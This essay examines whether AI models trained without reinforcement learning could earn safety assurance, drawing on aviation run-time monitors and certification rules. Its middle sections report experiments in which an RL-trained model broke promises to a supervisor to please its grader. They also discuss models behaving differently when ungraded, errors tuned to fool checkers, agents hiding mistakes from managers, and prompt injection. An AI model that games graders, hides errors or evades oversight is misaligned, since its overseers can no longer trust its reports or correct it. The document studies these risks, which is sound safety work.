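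*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have verified bubble sort, a slow method, but can't verify a much faster program. They let the fast program rearrange a list, but not add, delete or alter any items. A small verified program then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct however faulty the fast program is. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort can take 499,500.

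Most machines have no such test for a correct answer. For example, engineers often can't tell whether a flight computer's latest command is right. Under Sha's rule, the system checks only whether carrying out the command would leave the aircraft within its stability margin, where the safe controller can keep it under control. It rejects the command if the aircraft might end up outside that margin, and accepts it otherwise.

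Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, but its backup used control laws (the formulas that turn a pilot's inputs into movements of the aircraft's surfaces) based on those of the older 747. By 2008, the 747's laws had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software was supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the backup could handle. Years of service alone couldn't prove that the backup met aviation's strictest target, but engineers also understood it well. Boeing could therefore get the benefits of the new software while keeping the older technology as a backup.

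In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, Foo stresses that the reliability comes from the simple core, not from how much the two components differ. Sha also wants proof that faults in the complex component can't corrupt the core and that the core always runs on time. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that a safety case must identify anything the two components share, such as sensors, power, processors or memory. Reviewers of the Limerick nuclear plant had the same concern about the modules that connected both its main system and its backup to the pumps and valves.

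### A drone kept inside a boundary

Suppose that an AI program flies a survey drone over a field, and the drone must not cross the field's edge. The monitor measures the drone's position and speed, and the fallback is to brake and hover. If the drone flies towards the edge at speed *v*, takes time *t* to start braking and then slows down at a rate *a*, its stopping distance is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

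The table assumes a reaction time of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared. The last column adds 5 metres in case the drone is closer to the edge than its sensors indicate.

| Speed towards the edge | Distance before braking starts | Braking distance | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 3.1 m | 10.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 12.5 m | 22.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 50 m | 65 m |

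A fixed margin works badly here. With a 30-metre margin, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would still be moving at about 15 metres per second when it crossed the edge. A 65-metre margin would stop the drone in time, but in a square field 400 metres across it would put more than half of the area off limits, even to a drone that was barely moving. A margin that depends on speed would let the drone survey almost the whole field by slowing down near the edge.

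The engineers also have to know how well the fallback works. If a tailwind reduced the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the fast drone would need about 77 metres to stop and would overshoot the edge by about 12 metres. Engineers who had tested the brakes only in calm air would have to assume weaker braking and switch earlier. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) makes the general point that a switching rule is only as good as the engineers' knowledge of where the safe controller can recover. Better evidence about the simple component therefore lets engineers restrict the complex one less.

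The fallback also depends on the machine. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so it would have to turn. At 20 metres per second, with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, it would travel another *v*²/*a* = 100 metres towards the edge before flying parallel to it. That is twice the drone's braking distance.

Giving the advanced controller information from the safe one can also make a monitor less intrusive, because the advanced controller can then avoid triggering a switch. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that does this. But a monitor protects only against the dangers it checks for. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most driving monitors check for collisions and similar hazards, not for commands that would make the trip impossible to complete. Similarly, the boundary monitor would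 not stop a drone from hovering at the edge until its battery ran low.

### An aviation standard for run-time assurance

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out this design for unmanned aircraft. It separates the limit the aircraft must never cross from the earlier threshold at which the monitor acts, and counts any crossing of the limit as a failure of the whole system. The complex component can be almost anything that lacks the usual aviation evidence, including a machine-learning program or a part made for cars. The monitor, the switch and the fallback must meet the design assurance level that the aircraft's safety assessment requires.

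Another component checks the incoming data. For example, if the drone's satellite position jumped 500 metres in a second while its speed sensor showed 10 metres per second, the monitor shouldn't act on that position without question. ASTM counts a situation as covered only if the monitor can recognise the danger and a fallback can deal with it.

The standard also lets a manufacturer upgrade the complex component after certification with as little new approval as possible, whereas under DO-178C a change to the software can require much of its certification evidence to be re-examined. With a run-time monitor, the simple parts can stay unchanged while the component they monitor keeps improving. The capability lag then affects only parts that have little need for new technology.

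It is less clear how much regulators will accept. When ASTM wrote the standard, regulators had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such components. They were at least involved, since an FAA employee and a Boeing employee were among Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who explained the reasoning behind the revision.

### Safety nets for neural networks

Collision-avoidance systems tell pilots how to steer clear of other aircraft. ACAS X, a new family of these systems, takes its advice from tables that engineers compute in advance. The raw tables need hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4. A current flight-management computer may have only half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network trained to reproduce a table takes up far less space, but it will get some entries wrong.

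In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) from the German Aerospace Center deal with this by listing their networks' mistakes. They ran the networks on every entry in simplified versions of the tables. Wherever a network was wrong, they stored the correct advice in a separate list, the safety net. The system checks this list first and uses the network only for situations that aren't on it.

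For left and right turns, the networks got 99.65% of about 2.2 million table entries right, and the whole system took up about 5 megabytes. For climbs and descents, they got 97.77% of about 36 million right, and the roughly 800,000 corrections for the rest took up nearly all of that system's 230 megabytes. Both systems would fit on current hardware. A less accurate network would need a longer list of corrections, but the combined system would still match the table.

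That guarantee covers only the situations listed in the table. An aircraft will usually be between two of these situations, and the system then uses the nearest. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier project that proved agreement across continuous regions, but for a more restricted problem. Their own version is a proof of concept. The part that handles turns assumes both aircraft always fly at the same fixed speed, and each of its tables would need about 20,000 times as many entries to cover everything the real system must handle.

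The method works because someone has already worked out the right answer for every entry in the table. The neural network uses less memory than the table but doesn't give better advice, and if the table's advice were dangerous, the safety net would preserve it. The method is therefore a poor guide to guarding a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs just ten tokens long, and nobody has a table of correct answers to them.

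### Layers of simpler systems

Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to trust machine learning as little as possible, and would base the safety case on conventional components that guard the neural network. Assurance in aviation depends on understanding in detail how the software works. Engineers don't understand a neural network that well, because its behaviour comes from training on examples.

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this approach with attempts to show that the AI component itself is trustworthy, through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. The proposal for AI models trained without reinforcement learning (RL) takes the second approach, and they give it little encouragement. They think the basic difficulty of assurance is much the same whether a neural network is part of an RL system or a language model.

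The approach works best when a guard can detect danger without AI, as ordinary navigation equipment can for a drone. A self-driving car is harder, because its guard has to recognise other road users. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it fatally struck her. The system kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path as a result. A guard that relied on the same classifications would not have helped.

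A simpler guard could brake for any object ahead. It would be easier to verify, but it would brake abruptly and perhaps too often. Braking also doesn't prevent every kind of accident. In tests, existing emergency brakes did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding layers, as nuclear plants do. A limitation system, placed between a plant's control system and its shutdown system, can intervene to keep the plant within a safe range. The safety case relies on the shutdown system. The limitation system mainly makes shutdowns rarer, since they are disruptive and expensive.

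In a car, the main AI might mistake an object ahead for a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency system can't identify the object, so it would brake hard. A second, more cautious AI could change lanes before that happened. Suppose the main AI gets into such situations once every 1,000 hours and the second AI resolves 99% of them. The emergency system would then have to brake only once every 100,000 hours. If the second AI resolved only 90%, it would have to brake once every 10,000 hours. The more frequent braking would make the ride less comfortable, but a safety case that didn't rely on the second AI would still hold.

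Designers can also change the task so that a simple guard can handle it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own isolated track, so that it no longer needs sophisticated AI to detect its surroundings. This gives up some capability to get better evidence of safety, but the operator chooses which capability to lose.

Their claim that language models have no explicit model of the world, and are therefore bound to fail often, is now hard to reconcile with Claude's formal proofs for 123 software libraries. But their case for guards depends on how well engineers understand a system, not on how capable it is. The proofs support that case, since confidence in them comes from the program that checked them.

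### When the design works

A monitored system of this kind needs three things:

1. Engineers can define the unsafe region in advance.
2. There is a safe fallback, and it can take over in time.
3. Judging whether an action is safe is easier than doing the task.

The drone meets all three conditions, and so does UpDoc's insulin app, more or less, since its fixed dosing core limits what its conversational part can do. The conditions are much harder to meet for open-ended advice, because developers need to know where safe advice ends before they can build controls to enforce that limit. Developers often call the controls around a chatbot "guardrails", but the University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024) questions whether that idea is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific controls.

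Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether to stop a blood thinner before an operation. Stopping could cause a clot, and continuing could cause serious bleeding. The same answer may be right for one patient and dangerous for another, so engineers can't list the unsafe answers in advance. They could forbid the chatbot to discuss blood thinners, but that would be like barring the drone from most of the field.

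The obvious fallback is to refuse and tell the patient to ask a doctor, which is often sensible but not always safe. If the operation is the next morning and the patient can't reach anyone, they still have to decide whether to take tonight's tablet. Refusing may therefore leave the patient in danger, whereas hovering at least stops a drone from moving towards the edge.

Judging the answer also takes much of the knowledge needed to write it, including the patient's history and the type of operation. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a lay person probably couldn't verify an explanation of medical advice. Another AI model could judge the answer, as LawZero proposes for its Scientist AI, but engineers would then need evidence about that model too.

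Even a fairly accurate judge could block far more safe answers than dangerous ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and the judge blocks 95% of dangerous answers and 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it would block 95 of the 100 dangerous ones, along with 4,995 safe ones. About 98% of the blocked answers would be safe, and five dangerous ones would still get through. A stricter judge would miss fewer dangerous answers but block even more safe ones.

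An AI is easier to guard when its task is narrow. If a pharmacy's chatbot answered only questions about whether two listed drugs interact, a simple program could compare each answer with an approved table and show the table's entry if they differed. The AI would then mainly add convenience. It can add more on tasks with checkable results, such as writing a proof or a timetable, because it can find a solution that nobody had and a simple program can still check it.

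For tasks like these, a simple guard is an alternative to keeping a weaker AI model for safety, since users can have the strongest model and still rely on the guard. Open-ended advice has no such guard, so users have to rely much more on evidence about the model itself. A model trained without RL would be most valuable for this kind of work, if leaving out RL actually makes that evidence easier to get.

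## Whether a model trained without reinforcement learning can earn similar assurance

The second premise of the case for a tier of models trained without reinforcement learning (RL) is that these models could have safety evidence that RL-trained models lack. Neither kind of model can meet aviation's traditional evidence requirements, so any advantage has to come from other kinds of evidence.

### Why neural networks don't fit the usual process

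Under DO-178C, developers trace every piece of code back to a requirement. A neural network's code is a fairly short program that multiplies and adds numbers, and its behavior depends almost entirely on its weights. Engineers could train a small network to decide when to sound the landing-gear horn, using thousands of examples labelled "sound" or "silent". It might pass every test, but no single weight would correspond to the 500-foot limit. If some weights served no requirement, nobody could find and remove them.

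Test coverage also loses much of its meaning for a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The engineers could test the neural horn once, with the aircraft parked and the gear down, and have full coverage without hearing it sound.

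Leaving out RL does not help with these problems. A pretrained model and the RL-trained model built from it can have the same code and the same number of weights, and nobody can trace either model to requirements.

### Aviation's rules for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with what it calls learning assurance. Developers supply evidence about the training data, the learning process and the finished model's performance to make up for the missing links between requirements and code. For example, they have to show that the data represent the conditions the system will meet in service, and quantify how well the model's performance carries over to new inputs. If they move the model to a different processor, they have to determine which evidence still applies.

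So far the rules cover only part of AI. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics makers, EASA decided to exclude machine learning from level A and B functions at first and to accept only offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers before it enters service. The agency's guidance up to 2024 mentioned reinforcement learning (RL) and unsupervised learning, which has no known answers to learn from, but didn't fully address either. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft that covers RL and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and logic, and took comments on it until 12 August.

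EUROCAE and SAE International, a US standards body, are following much the same order in a standard they are writing together, ED-324/ARP6983. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, limits the first issue to frozen models trained by supervised learning and to functions up to level C, and leaves RL for the second issue. The committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on RL is due in June 2027.

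The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one by Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, in which a small neural network suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. The function is only level D, because the pilot makes the decision. Collins described the network's intended operating conditions, training data, training process and test results, and the FAA agreed that evidence of this kind could show compliance.

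Higher levels will take longer. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 research project, calls for new standards and certification processes made for AI. It also examines run-time monitors.

EASA's sequence mostly shows which methods were easier to assure, not that models trained without RL are safer. In supervised learning, every test example has a known right answer, so engineers can count a network's mistakes. An RL-trained controller often has no such answers to check against, so engineers have to judge long series of actions by their results. EASA also left symbolic AI until the 2026 draft, although its rules are among the easiest for people to inspect, so covering a method late doesn't mean that EASA considers it dangerous.

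The early guidance was also written for small networks and narrow tasks. Pretraining a language model resembles supervised learning, since the next token serves as the right answer. But people would want to certify the model for giving sound advice, and the training data don't label which advice is sound. In a conference paper from September, EASA (2026) lists large language models next to RL as emerging technologies that still need discussion. A language model trained without RL would therefore have no initial advantage in certification.

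The FAA might give the model's training history even less weight. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency worries that ED-324 focuses on how developers make a model instead of how the finished model performs. Whether developers used RL is a fact about how they made the model. Neither agency has accepted the absence of RL as evidence of safety.

### Evidence that RL changes a model's aims

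Regulators would have a reason to care about RL if experiments showed that it gives models aims that ordinary tests miss. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, looked for one such aim. They define a reward-seeking model as one that adjusts its behaviour to what it has learned about its grader's preferences. This is hard to detect because graders, users and developers usually want the same thing, so the team had to create a conflict between those preferences.

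Researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while the company's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

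| Version of o3 | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in the run, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. The right-hand rates are also worrying because, after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one did. A developer who ran only that test would have concluded that RL had made the model more honest.

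A general improvement in absorbing new documents is unlikely to explain why the grader had more influence on later versions. Højmark and colleagues checked this by comparing four versions of o3 on 14 coding tests involving harmless habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew during RL when the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law, although the growth was small and uncertain on some of the tests. Results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

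The experiment compares a little RL with a lot, but the second premise needs a comparison with no RL. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) came closer to this by independently repeating the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after RL with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on one model, which had probably been through much less RL than o3, so it doesn't refute the original result. It does suggest that RL, at least in modest amounts, can leave a model largely free of reward-seeking.

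One theory is that training on a wide variety of tasks favors reward-seeking. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 kinds of task. A habit that suits only one kind, such as a trick for passing a certain kind of software test, earns reward only there, while working out what the grader wants can earn reward on all 100. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that, with enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare. If that is right, the broad RL used to train the most capable models is also the kind most likely to produce reward-seeking.

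Researchers are beginning to measure these pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for identifying which pressures make a trait more common during RL. Better measurements could strengthen the case for avoiding RL. They could also show developers how to remove the harmful pressures, which would remove much of the reason for a non-RL tier.

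The effect of RL also depends on what it rewards. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat for reward. On one coding habit, the grader's average influence was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

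RL can also improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI used it to train models on beneficial traits and found improvements on tests well outside the training data, which persisted when testers put the models under adversarial pressure. A developer who gave up RL would lose this tool. The o3 results are a reason for caution, because a model that had only learned that graders reward good behaviour might also do well on such tests.

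### Goals copied from human writing

A model can pick up unwanted behaviour even if its training uses no rewards. If a text begins with a manager deciding to hide a fault from an inspector, the most likely continuation may well be a convincing lie, and a better predictor will write a more convincing one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that models trained to imitate human writing may copy human drives such as self-preservation.

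The o3 experiment offers some evidence of how strongly training without rewards can shape a model's behavior. The models learned from the invented documents by ordinary next-token prediction, yet the late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading one set and 9% after reading another. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to make copies of gpt-oss-120b that tried to please a chosen party. This worked well when that party was the grader. The original model already leaned that way, so the result doesn't show that a model with no past RL would be as easy to train. But a developer could clearly add reward-seeking to a "non-RL" model by training it to copy the wrong examples.

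### The safety argument for Scientist AI

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, wants to avoid the unwanted goals that AI systems can pick up from either reinforcement learning or imitation. Its planned system, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a formal argument that training such a predictor is very unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

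The first step changes the data. If a forum post claims that a drug is harmless, an ordinary model learns to write similar posts. Scientist AI would instead record that a certain person made the claim on a certain date. It would treat "the drug is harmless" as a separate statement and estimate its probability from all the evidence, allowing for the possibility that the person was mistaken or was selling the drug. A user who asked about the drug would get that estimate.

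Training also has to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it ignores the effects a prediction has once someone uses it. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and may not choose between versions by how well they did in service. RL on real-world outcomes breaks this rule. A company would also break it by training 20 models without RL and keeping the one its customers liked best, because that might be the one that flatters them most. Leaving out RL therefore doesn't guarantee consequence-invariance, although choosing among 20 models would be a far weaker form of selection than RL over millions of scored attempts.

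Finally, a guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would add too much risk of harm. The danger is then a predictor that wrongly reports low risks. The central result limits the chance of getting one:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose that, before training has favoured any predictor, all possible predictors are grouped with others that have about the same training loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

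Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many false reassurances that fit together. If a harmful plan needed 20 wrong safety judgments, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening by accident, all 20 would happen together once in 10²⁰ tries.

That calculation treats the 20 errors as independent, but a single flaw inside the predictor could produce all of them, like a bug shared by every channel of a reactor's protection system. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a flaw would still be very rare among predictors with the same loss, and that nothing in training would select for it, since training never rewards the harm. This is the weakest point in the argument. If some goal-directed mechanism also made training easier, training might favour it, and *C* could be large. The theorem assumes a limit on *C*. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to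 expect a low one, but those reasons need experimental support.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes such experiments and calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions. The argument covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, and leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, malicious prompts and larger systems built around the predictor. It also measures danger against what the training data support, so the predictor could count as safe and still miss a drug interaction that was missing from the data.

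A developer also couldn't apply the method as it stands, because Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for converting raw text into labelled statements but don't supply a finished way to do it. Their argument therefore gives little support to the models a non-RL tier could offer soon, which would learn from ordinary text. It is better evidence that someone could one day design a model whose training supports a safety case.

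### How a predictor becomes an agent

A system built on a predictor can pursue a goal even if the predictor has none. Suppose a program gives a pretrained model the opening of a log kept by an expert assistant whose job is to cut a hospital's drug costs. The model predicts the next entry, perhaps an email to a supplier. The program sends the email, adds the reply to the log and asks for another entry. The model only predicts entries, but the system as a whole works to cut costs and changes its plan when something gets in the way. If the log reaches a point where a determined assistant would hide a mistake from its manager, the model may predict an entry that hides it.

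Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent. In their design, separate code that engineers can audit would handle any actions.

One advantage of a goal that comes from a prompt over one that comes from RL is that people can read it. The hospital can see what it asked for and change it. This helps less if the model also reads emails or web pages, because any of them could contain text that redirects it. The advantage is greatest when the operator controls everything the model reads, as in a system that checks documents against a fixed rulebook.

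### Three million checked answers

An assessor who can't establish how a model works may still be able to estimate how often it fails from a record of its answers. By the rule of three, if the model gave three million answers without a serious error, the assessor could be 95% confident that it makes serious errors in no more than about one in a million answers. An AI service that answers a million questions a day produces three million answers in three days.

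But the answers count only if somebody checks them. If an expert needs five minutes for each, checking three million takes 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 140 people. At $100 an hour, that costs $25 million. A company with many customers could afford this for a version it meant to keep for years, but hardly for one it planned to replace in three months. A single serious error among the three million would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million, and retraining the model to fix it would restart the count.

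A model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) could build the same service record just as quickly if its developer stopped updating it. Service history gives a tier of models trained without RL an advantage only if its versions stay in use longer, or if the same clean record is stronger evidence of their safety.

The second possibility is worth taking seriously because checkers miss things. If they catch a share *d* of serious errors, a clean record of *n* answers supports only this bound:

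error rate ≤ 3 / (*n* × *d*)

With three million answers, the bound is 1.25 in a million if the checkers catch 80% of serious errors, and 10 in a million if they catch 10%. An assessor can estimate this catch rate, *d*, by planting known errors among the answers. If the checkers find 160 out of 200, *d* is about 80%, provided real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

RL could reduce *d*, the chance that a checker catches an error. When raters score a model's answers, training discourages the errors they notice and can reward the ones that fool them, so the remaining errors may be unusually persuasive. Models trained only to copy human writing haven't been trained on raters' scores, although they can copy persuasive human mistakes. Researchers could measure the difference by giving checkers answers from two models with the same pretraining, only one of which then had RL. If the checkers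 caught many more of the non-RL model's errors, a clean record would be stronger evidence that it was reliable, and an assessor would have a practical reason to prefer it.

The checked answers must also be typical of the rest. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the o3 study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn that a reward-seeking model may do well on safety tests and behave differently where nobody is grading. Three million test answers would reveal little about how such a model behaves outside tests. Assessors can reduce the problem by picking answers at random from ordinary use, after the model has given them, so that nothing in the question marks it as a test.

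Even a representative sample says little about rare questions. Suppose an AI system advises pharmacists, and its three million checked answers contain no serious errors:

| Kind of question | Checked answers | 95% upper bound on serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 3 million | 1 in a million |
| A kind that makes up 1 in 100 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A kind that makes up 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

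For a patient taking an uncommon combination of drugs, the last row is the relevant one. The mix of questions also changes. If a new drug came to account for 1% of questions, and the frozen model got one in 1,000 of those seriously wrong, questions about that drug alone would lead to ten serious errors per million answers. In its September paper, EASA asks how operators will detect this kind of drift after a system enters service, whatever method its developers used to train it.

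Questions also arrive in bursts. After a drug recall, 100 pharmacists might ask nearly the same thing in one week and get nearly the same answer. If every question in the record came in such a burst, three million answers might contain only as much information as 30,000 independent ones, and the bound would rise to one in 10,000.

Errors also do more harm when they come in bursts. At one serious error per million answers, a service that gives 100 million answers a year would make about 100 serious errors. If they were spread over the year, users might notice the first few and warn the rest. But every copy of a frozen model has the same weights, so if a new drug warning led many users to ask the same question, all 100 errors could come in a single afternoon.

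An operator could reduce this risk by having a second model check the first, much as nuclear plants use backup systems of a different design. A non-RL checker would be trained differently from the strongest models, but if it started from the same pretrained model as the one it checked, the two would probably make many of the same factual errors. Pretraining the checker separately, on different data, would make it more useful but also much more expensive.

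## Whether users would accept and pay for a lagging AI model

Even if leaving out reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model easier to trust, users would have to choose it over stronger models on the market, and a developer would have to keep making it. What users would give up depends mostly on the work they want done.

### Fixed and competitive tasks

A task is fixed if success means meeting a standard that doesn't change, and competitive if success means doing better than somebody else. Flying an aircraft is a fixed task, because it doesn't get harder when a rival airline buys a faster computer. Forecasting a share price is competitive, because a forecast makes money only if it beats the forecasts already reflected in the price. Negotiation is also competitive, because advice is worth less when the other side has better advice.

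Suppose one frozen model checks customs forms against a rulebook and gets 99.5% of them right. Another advises companies in negotiations, where the other side always uses the newest model. Chess ratings offer a way to put numbers on the negotiations. A player rated *G* points below an opponent can expect to win this share of games, counting a draw as half a win:

1 / (1 + 10^(*G*/400))

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the newest negotiating model gains 100 rating points a year.

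| Age of the frozen model | Customs forms it gets right | Negotiations it wins |
|---|---|---|
| New | 99.5% | 50% |
| 1 year | 99.5% | 36% |
| 2 years | 99.5% | 24% |
| 4 years | 99.5% | 9% |

The customs model can even cope with new rules, because its operator can put the current rulebook in the prompt without touching the weights.

A lag can still do harm in a fixed task that the older model hasn't mastered. If the lagging model finds 90% of cancers and the stronger one finds 96%, the lag means six more missed cancers for every hundred patients who have the disease, even though cancer detection isn't a competitive task. Firms can also compete on price. If two translation firms deliver equally accurate work and one runs a model that costs ten times as much, that firm will probably lose customers. Airlines mostly avoid this problem because certification applies to all of them.

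Some tasks that look fixed can get harder as other AI models improve. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, said that companies could soon use an honest predictor as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's riskier actions. Catching accidents, such as an agent about to delete the wrong database, is close to a fixed task. But if newer agents get better at disguising harmful actions, a guardrail that lags behind them has the same problem as the old negotiating model.

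### What a year's lag means in AI

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026. People could solve every environment in it, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Anyone still using the best model from March was then eight months behind, with a model that failed almost all of a test the newest one mostly passed. This test exaggerates the general pace of progress, though, because its designers chose problems that AI models couldn't yet solve.

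The lags in older sectors are much longer in years. Orion's processor has a lag of 24 years, and the US guidance on multicore chips in aircraft has a lag of 19. The Limerick nuclear plant's new digital platform got its first US approval in 2000, and hospitals keep some devices for 10 to 30 years.

A year's lag leaves an AI model much further behind than it would a chip. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The RAD750 space processor went on sale in 2001, and a commercial chip from 2015 was about 1,800 times as fast for the same power. At 13-fold a year, the cost of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 1,800 in ln(1,800) / ln(13) ≈ 2.9 years. Speed per watt and cost per benchmark score are different measures, but an AI model three years behind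 is clearly closer to a 14-year-old chip than to a three-year-old one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, which makes it a broader measure than any one test. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best available score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 seven months later, again a rate of about 15 points a year.

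At that rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 on Anthropic's own version of the index is about a year and a half of progress. (Epoch gives o3 a score of 147 and Anthropic gives it 149, so the two scales are close.) Anthropic's models had similar but smaller gaps. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

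The lag would probably grow. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, to their release dates and how well their pretrained versions predicted text. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (6.9 / 13.3 = 52%) came from something other than better pretraining. The 95% range for that share is wide, from 35% to 75%.

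A non-RL tier that kept up in pretraining but got none of the other gains would therefore fall about half a year further behind each year. If it started a year and a half behind, it would be three and a half years behind after four years. This estimate is pessimistic because some of the other gains came from supervised fine-tuning and similar methods that the tier could also use. It also assumes that closed models behave like open ones, and Ivanov isn't sure that they do.

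RL might also run into limits. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares improving OpenAI's reasoning models through more RL with letting them use more computing for each answer. An improvement that takes 100 times as much computing per answer takes about 10,000 times as much computing for RL. Such increases were practical while developers used very little computing for RL, but Ord expects further ones to become impractical.

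The slowdown isn't visible yet. Epoch's frontier trend had kept its faster pace up to March 2026. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, notes in a November 2026 addition that the pace of Anthropic's models roughly doubled in late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's did, and suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later. If that is right, RL doubled the pace at two companies, and a developer that gave it up might be stuck with the slower pace.

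### Faster progress in pretraining

Progress in pretraining has sped up, which is the best news for a non-RL tier. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

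GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 give a rough idea of how much such gains raise capability without large-scale RL. Lowering the loss from about 0.903 to 0.876 raised the score from 127 to 137. At that rate, a model would match o3's score of 149 at a loss of about 0.84, and OpenAI has already gone below that. A non-RL model built on the best pretraining of late 2026 might then be about as capable as the best RL-trained models of spring 2025.

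A trend line based on only two points is unreliable, though. Extended to a loss of 0.76, it would give a non-RL model a score of 180, far above what GPT-5.4 Pro reached with RL in March. The two models used to draw the line had also been through some RL from human feedback.

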